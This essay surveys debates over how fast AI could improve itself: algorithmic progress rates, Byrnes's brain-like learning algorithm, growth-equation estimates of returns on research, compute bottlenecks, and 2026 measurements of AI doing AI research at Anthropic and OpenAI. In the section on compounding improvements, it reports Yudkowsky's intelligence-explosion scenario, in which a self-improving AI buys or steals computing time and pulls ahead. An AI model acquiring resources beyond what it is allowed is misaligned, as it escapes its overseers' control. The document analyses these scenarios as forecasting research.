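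Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the gains equal a doubling of computing power every 5 to 14 months. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, collects three estimates of roughly three or four times a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

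These rates lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a small team has a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.6 a year, the team could train a model as good as GPT-4 after almost 15 years. At a factor of 3 a year, it would take a little over six years, and at a factor of 60, less than two.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure measures catching up, which means matching an earlier model's level, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. A commenter on the same post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a huge improvement. The commenter agreed that followers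 can match such models with relatively little compute, but considered this separate from progress in the best methods. In the 2000s picture, the small team was supposed to reach a new level before anyone else, so evidence about catching up does little to support it.

A second problem is that many improvements help only those who already have a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to see what each contributed, and together these explained less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error,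 and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The group's own summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that some of the apparently steady progress in ideas may be an effect of growing compute. If so, my forecasts for the small team are too optimistic, because they apply gains from large budgets to a small one. A small team would also find it harder to discover an idea like the transformer, whose advantage is least visible on the machines the team can afford.

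The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of ingenuity with limited hardware. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips. Even DeepSeek's run would have taken a single GPU over 300 years. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale.

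### Byrnes's brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the strongest recent defense of the old claim, Steven Byrnes accepts nearly all of this evidence but argues that it concerns the wrong kind of program. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doesn't expect large language models (LLMs) to become superintelligent at any scale. He expects someone to eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that needs very little compute.

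Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a single general learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. The instructions for building a brain must fit into the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, without any change to it for each task. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He rejects the objection that somebody would have found it by now, pointing out that people also took a long time to put wheels on suitcases and that decades of confusion about cause and effect ended in a simple theory.

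Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute developers used for LLMs in 2022, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP if GPT-4 is the standard. Training would take a long time on one gaming GPU, and he says researchers would more likely use about ten professional GPUs and finish in a couple of weeks. The figures roughly agree, since ten of Cannell's GPUs would take a little over three weeks at full speed. *Foom & Doom 1* does not argue for the guess but refers to an earlier post by Byrnes on the brain's computation.

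Byrnes also expects the remaining research to take little work. Once the new method does anything that looks impressive, he expects it to be between 0 and 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes explains the difference by how the systems learn. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human text, but it's unclear how they then get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system has to learn without this help, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Whatever lets it reach human understanding should also carry it further with little extra work.

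Byrnes therefore expects takeoff to last two years at most, and possibly a single training run, even if the AI does no AI research. He uses a formula from Bostrom in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving. Byrnes assumes that the difficulty will be low, whereas people who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs assume that it is high but that automated researchers will supply enough effort to outweigh it. Self-improvement could still happen in his version, but the AI would already be far more capable than people by then, so it would only shorten a takeoff that was already short. His version therefore keeps the second claim of the 2000s but doesn't need the third. It also implies an enormous overhang, because he expects the world's existing chips to be able to run hundreds of millions of such minds.

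### Objections and replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a poor version of the new method would come before a good one. The poor version might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain, but somebody with a large cluster would run it anyway. He expects a large cluster to produce a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He added that a method with a simple core can still take a lot of work to develop. One could explain the core of modern LLMs in 30 pages, but they took many years of research to reach their current state.

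Byrnes had partly anticipated this. He argued that progress would be slow only if something kept holding the method back after it had become impressive, through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he couldn't think of anything that would. Greenblatt suggested that the obstacle could be the work of making the algorithm as efficient as the brain. Another commenter suggested that the brain might combine some twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. Because evolution works in small steps, the commenter argued, each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, so AI researchers who had found only some of them would have a useful but limited system. Byrnes answered that such a system would be no better than an LLM, so nobody would consider it impressive until researchers had found nearly all the innovations.

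This answer supports his figure of 30 person-years by starting the count later. The better LLMs become, the more a new method must do to impress anyone, and the less work then remains to reach superintelligence. That may well be true, but it makes the claim less about how hard superintelligence is to build and more about how late people would notice it coming.

They also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thought developers would combine the new method with human data, because that brings results earlier, and that this would smooth out the takeoff. Byrnes doubted that imitation would help, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and he thought a reflex to repeat it would get in the way of understanding. He compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his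 view, since it suggests LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method, using vast computing resources, would then overtake people over a year or two.

AlphaZero's progress was less abrupt than Byrnes's use of it suggests. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times more compute. He put the chance of the full basement scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 high-end GPUs goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks before any better-equipped group has powerful AI, at about 3 percent. He counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against the scenario, but only by a factor of about two, so someone who started out very confident in it would hardly need to change their mind.

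In July 2026 Byrnes added a note on algorithmic efficiency. He thinks people exaggerate the long series of improvements to LLMs, and that the real improvements come from LLMs' reliance on large amounts of data and compute. A brain-like method would not share this reliance, so he sees no reason to expect a similarly long series of improvements to it.

### What LLMs can and cannot refute

The claim that a small team with ordinary hardware could be the first to build the most capable AI has proved wrong for the methods that now produce such AI. This holds even though costs have fallen, because the pioneers kept using more compute while the followers were catching up.

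Evidence about LLMs can't rule out an undiscovered algorithm that needs far less computing power. Measurements of how transformers improve with compute apply only to transformers, and Byrnes predicts a break with those trends. If LLMs reach superintelligence first, his argument will no longer matter much, but that wouldn't show that such an algorithm doesn't exist. The brain is good evidence that a human-level mind can run on about as much computation as a handful of modern chips supply.

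The brain is weaker evidence about how much computation training takes. A child's brain begins with a design that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and a count of the operations in one lifetime leaves out that search. Byrnes would answer that the genome is too small to hold much of a design, but even a small design can take a lot of computation to find, especially if researchers have to train one candidate after another to see which works.

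Such experiments have only recently become affordable. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that a human lifetime of computation takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and that this would cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 within five years. In 2008, the Roadrunner supercomputer would have needed almost ten years for a single attempt. On that estimate, a small team in the 2000s would have needed a program that learned much more efficiently than the brain, while a small team today would only need one that learned as efficiently.

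## Whether the improvements compound

With enough hardware, a small team could start a self-improving program. Its progress would then depend on how much each improvement helped it find the next one. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought the process would almost certainly either stall or explode. In 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he presented how much each improvement would help with the next as an open problem and asked for models that evidence could contradict.

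He called the unknown quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get better algorithms or faster or more computers, each of which increases its capacity to think. The return is the capacity it gains relative to the thinking it put in.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further step takes many times more work than the last, so an AI soon gains almost nothing by reinvesting. In "intelligence combustion", AIs join an economy of seven billion people and gradually speed it up. He associated this view with Hanson, who expected the world economy's doubling time to fall to between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI with high enough returns on reinvestment rewrites its own software, buys or steals computing time, and pulls ahead without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky expected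 the explosion, but he now allowed that the period before superintelligence might last from seconds to years.

### Brains, chess programs and chips

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. A blind process working at a steady rate had kept producing smarter brains with no obvious slowdown. He reasoned that if the process itself also became smarter, progress should accelerate.

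He found another clue in the size of the human brain, which is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If additional thinking brought little benefit, brains would evolve to be smaller, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, for example to the immune system. Human brains grew instead, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may spend more on lighting.

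This is fair evidence against the idea that self-improvement would fizzle because every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, but we can infer little from it about speed. Yudkowsky admitted that he could draw only qualitative conclusions, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably comes from brain design, and nobody can separate the effects of design from those of size. He also pointed out a selection effect, since there is nobody to notice on planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve. The fossil record also ends at the human level, so it can't show how hard the next improvements are.

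Chess programs gave mixed evidence. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, which suggests diminishing returns. But better algorithms let Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above Deep Blue's with less than a quarter of the computing power, and a player with a 500-point lead can expect to score about 95 percent. People wrote those algorithms, however, and getting better at chess does not make a program better at programming, so one improvement does not help produce the next.

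Yudkowsky recalled asking Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace beyond the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, since engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should speed it up. He no longer took the halving series from his 1996 essay literally, but he kept a weaker claim. If the difficulty of improving chips rose so fast that even AI engineers couldn't speed up progress, human engineers should have progressed much more slowly than they did.

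But the human effort didn't stay constant either. Intel, the chip maker, put exponentially more money and researcher hours into each generation, so it is useful to compare the growth of the effort with the growth of the result. Yudkowsky noted that computing power had doubled in less time than the investment had. Economists now make the same comparison for AI software.

Hanson distrusted the whole approach. He thought people should show that a new abstraction is useful in familiar cases before applying it to distant ones, and nobody had measured the "difficulty" of improving a mind. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague predictions.

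### Two formulas without a clock

The philosopher Chalmers had identified the same gap. His "proportionality thesis", as Yudkowsky quotes it, is that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If this is true, the gains don't shrink from one redesign to the next, so intelligence can't level off below a limit the way it would if each gain were half the last.

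But the thesis doesn't include a timescale. Suppose each AI designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent. Intelligence then doubles in a little over seven generations, which takes about seven months if a generation lasts a month and 36 years if it lasts five years. It is also unclear what "10 percent more intelligent" means, since nobody has a scale for measuring intelligence in this sense.

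Byrnes's formula, effort divided by difficulty, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Suppose an AI supplies all the effort and becomes twice as capable. If recalcitrance stays the same, the AI improves twice as fast, so its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles, its intelligence keeps rising by the same amount each year.

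For a given amount of effort, lower recalcitrance makes the takeoff faster, so this formula can fit any speed with a suitable choice of recalcitrance. The only way to measure recalcitrance is to observe how much progress a known amount of effort has produced.

### The growth equation

Economists have replaced Bostrom's two terms with quantities that researchers can at least roughly measure. Their model comes from Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. In the version that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take as their starting point for AI, A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labor:

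growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the speed by only 41 percent, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles in efficiency, unless more researchers join.

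Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in step with A. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, determines whether the speedup from more researchers outweighs the slowdown from harder problems. It is the number of times the software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

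In an example where β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The second takes 10.4 months, the third takes about 9, and infinitely many would fit into about 93 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into 24 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes three and a half years.

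Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the series of doublings must end early. Suppose there is room for ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement. With r at 1.2, the software reaches that limit after about 70 months, and even the last doubling takes three and a half months. With r at 2, it gets there in just under 24 months, and the last doubling takes 17 hours. An r slightly above 1 therefore means accelerating progress over years rather than a takeoff in days.

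Even these figures rest on a generous assumption. With β at 1, an r of 2 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress four times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that it makes progress at most twice as fast (λ is at most 1). Under that assumption, each doubling must take more than half as long as the one before, so the whole series takes more than twice as long as the first doubling, however high r is. If λ is 1 and r is 2, the series lasts 41 months instead of 24.

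The length of the first doubling therefore matters more than r for the speed of a takeoff, and it could be much shorter than 12 months if AI researchers arrive all at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI does expert-level research at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. If research labor increased a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, progress would become about 32 times faster, and a 12-month doubling would take about 12 days. Most of that speedup would come from the sudden increase in labor, before any compounding. But a gradual shift of research from people to AI would spread the increase over time, and a thousand times as many researchers would still have to share the same chips for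 their experiments.

### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers build one model and then use it to help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit before any given date, so capability stays finite no matter how much each cycle adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential. For capability to become infinite, as the equation predicts when r is above 1, the cycles would have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

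Fermi's reactor shows how much the generation time matters. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and that k was above 1 only because of them, so the intensity took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. He also compares an investment that returns a hundredfold after a year with one that gains 0.1 percent an hour, which grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the hourly gains are reinvested.

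He expected AI to be like the prompt neutrons, because it could edit its own software without waiting for new chips. With today's methods, developers still have to wait for training. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. At four generations a year, a thousandfold gain in one year would require each model to be 5.6 times as good as the last. A takeoff lasting a week would leave no time to train a successor. Developers might avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how far they could take this.

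### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, built an early formal model of takeoff in 2023, centered on compute. Later work has concentrated on r, which researchers estimate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, Davidson and Houlden (2025) studied computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at several fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these results and adds his own, which is based mainly on the falling cost of running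 language models.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |

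Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chess, one of Yudkowsky's examples, is the lowest.

Chan and colleagues use central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half. In the worked example above, where the first doubling takes 12 months, a tenfold speedup takes 83 months if r is 1.2 and 23 months if r is 1.9, so their result depends on a faster start.

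Both of the growth rates behind these estimates are uncertain. Tadepalli assumes that research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. If efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, which is one of the lower published estimates, r is about 0.55. If it improved threefold, r is 1.3, and if it improved tenfold, which is also a published estimate, r is 2.7. The same method can therefore predict that progress will fizzle out or accelerate strongly, depending on which estimate of efficiency growth is used.

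Research effort is no easier to measure. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and developers' stocks of chips have grown too. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of chips. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort and grows at that rate, total effort grows about threefold a year. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would then imply an r of only about 1.

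An estimate from past data may not hold in the future. Developers have already collected some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and choosing a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Some parts of the software have little room to improve. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then slows down because the other parts haven't kept up.

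### More researchers or better ones

In the growth equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any number of brilliant ones. Yudkowsky thought larger or faster minds would be worth more than additional minds, and better-designed minds would be worth the most. On his view, r measures the least important kind of growth. Ord similarly calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also use their research to become more intelligent.

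Tadepalli shows that the same simplification can also make an explosion look too easy. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If quantity can't replace quality, running more copies of an AI doesn't help with the tasks it can't do.

He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

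His estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the non-profit METR. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do. He attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to better software and arrives at a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

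Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

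The capability estimate makes the strong assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none above it. A short task that requires unusual judgment might be automated much later than a routine task that takes a week. If a few such tasks remain and research can't proceed without them, the speed of research will still depend on how quickly people can do them.

### Whether experiments need more chips

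Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. This may be its most serious omission, because AI research is largely experimental, and better software increases the number of AI researchers without increasing the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

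Whether additional labor can make up for scarce chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At a very high elasticity, they are almost interchangeable. A fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research output only if the elasticity is below 1. If labor and chips matter equally and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labor can at most double output. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, so an intelligence explosion could go a long way before the chip supply stopped it.

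In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion would require in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, labor counts only in proportion to its share of research effort, so r has to exceed 3 when that share is one third. If it is below 1, the acceleration can continue indefinitely only if ideas become easier to find as the software improves. If ideas did become easier to find in this way, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion without AI.

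Nearly all the estimates of r in the table are too low to pass the test in the middle case. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's post, the compute bottleneck reduces returns about threefold, to below 1.

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that labor and compute probably limit each other in this way. They acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate of how strong the limit is in AI research, but noted that inputs in other parts of the economy often can't easily replace each other. They concluded that a software-driven acceleration would last only until it ran short of compute, and that its length would depend on the strength of the limit. Davidson quotes their reasoning in his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

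Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research by comparing how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of labor and compute. Their estimates ranged from labor and compute being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Whether the improvements compound depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, more efficient software lets them run more tests on the same chips. If they have to test each idea near the size of the largest models, each test needs more computing power as those models grow. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, write that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments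 have to grow this way. Small experiments can mislead. For example, they understate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale. But developers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find ways to do this better.

Cunningham and colleagues propose testing whether the loop is strong enough today by measuring how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. This doesn't require settling the question above, because the result already reflects any shortage of chips or human judgment. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their calculation, each additional point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared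 is 9 percent, and they think the figure has been rising.

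## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

The test that Cunningham and colleagues proposed requires knowing how much more research gets done when AI improves. Outsiders have had little data on this, and it came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released much more data, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how quickly the company was improving its models. AI now clearly does a large share of the work on its successors, but it is less clear how much this speeds up progress, partly because the published figures measure different things.

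### More code, faster tasks, faster progress

Suppose a research team needs 20 working days to test an idea: 8 days writing and fixing code, 2 days deciding what to try and judging the result, and 10 days waiting for chips to run the experiment. If an AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the 8 days become 1 and the test takes 13 days, so the team tests ideas about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the test would take 12 days, so faster coding alone can't speed the team up by more than about 1.67 times. The team could start other experiments while it waits, but only if it has spare chips.

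The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The models may also improve less than 1.5 times as fast, even though the team tests 1.5 times as many ideas. If the team tried its most promising ideas first, the additional ones will on average help less.

AI also changes which tasks people take on. In a survey about AI tools, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, and "value", what a person's team or managers would find valuable. People may use AI for many extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, which raises the measured speedup more than the value. For example, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years.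 But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

### How much of the work AI does

That example comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which appeared in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails.) The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also found that human code review had become a bottleneck.

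In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the automation on Epoch AI's scale, from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for full autonomy.

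At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

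The rise to 26 percent may look more sudden than the underlying change. If Claude was already doing much of a task in February and needed slightly less direction by August, the task could move from level 3 to level 4 and count fully toward the increase. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A commenter on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

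The 26 percent also can't be converted directly into a speedup. If those tasks had taken 26 percent of the total time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast, provided nothing else changed. But people still spend time supervising those tasks, and Claude also speeds up much of the other work.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Before June, they had run for less time than the people worked. But running time measures effort, including effort that produces nothing useful.

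These figures can't be compared, because Anthropic sorts tasks by who leads them and OpenAI counts hours. Both companies are also reporting on products they sell.

### Set goals and open questions

AI has improved fastest on research tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4× speedup.

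Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people. It resembles Yudkowsky's example of the optimizing compiler, since the program does the same thing faster until there is no inefficiency left to remove. The code for large training runs probably has much less room for improvement, because engineers already have strong reasons to optimize it.

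Anthropic also had a team of agents work on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from the weak model's performance on its own, at 0 percent, to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, at 100 percent. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 worth of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

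Real research often has no scoring rules, and someone has to decide what to try next. To test how well models make that decision, Anthropic picked 129 moments from records of its researchers working with Claude, all points where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

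Anthropic had chosen moments where the researcher's decision left room for improvement. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Models have therefore become better at getting a stuck project moving again, but that improvement is weak evidence that they could run a project from the start.

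In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a whole project, giving them unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can produce working code and finished experiments without producing research that experts accept.

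In OpenAI's records of everyday use, agents needed a person to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July among tasks whose outcome it could establish, but the technology writer Ramez Naam saw no clear improvement in OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks.

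### Whether progress has become faster

None of these figures measures how quickly the models themselves are improving. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as without AI. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model and its tests, still reported no sustained doubling due to AI. The card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

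METR reached a higher figure in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers had interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

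Their main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models.

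METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. The ordinary growth in compute that had driven earlier progress could still be contributing as much as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI on its own would have brought it to 1.8, so METR's central guess is compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI had not yet doubled the pace.

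The estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models are (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

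Progress can also accelerate without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thought that causes other than AI assistance had played a large role in late 2025.

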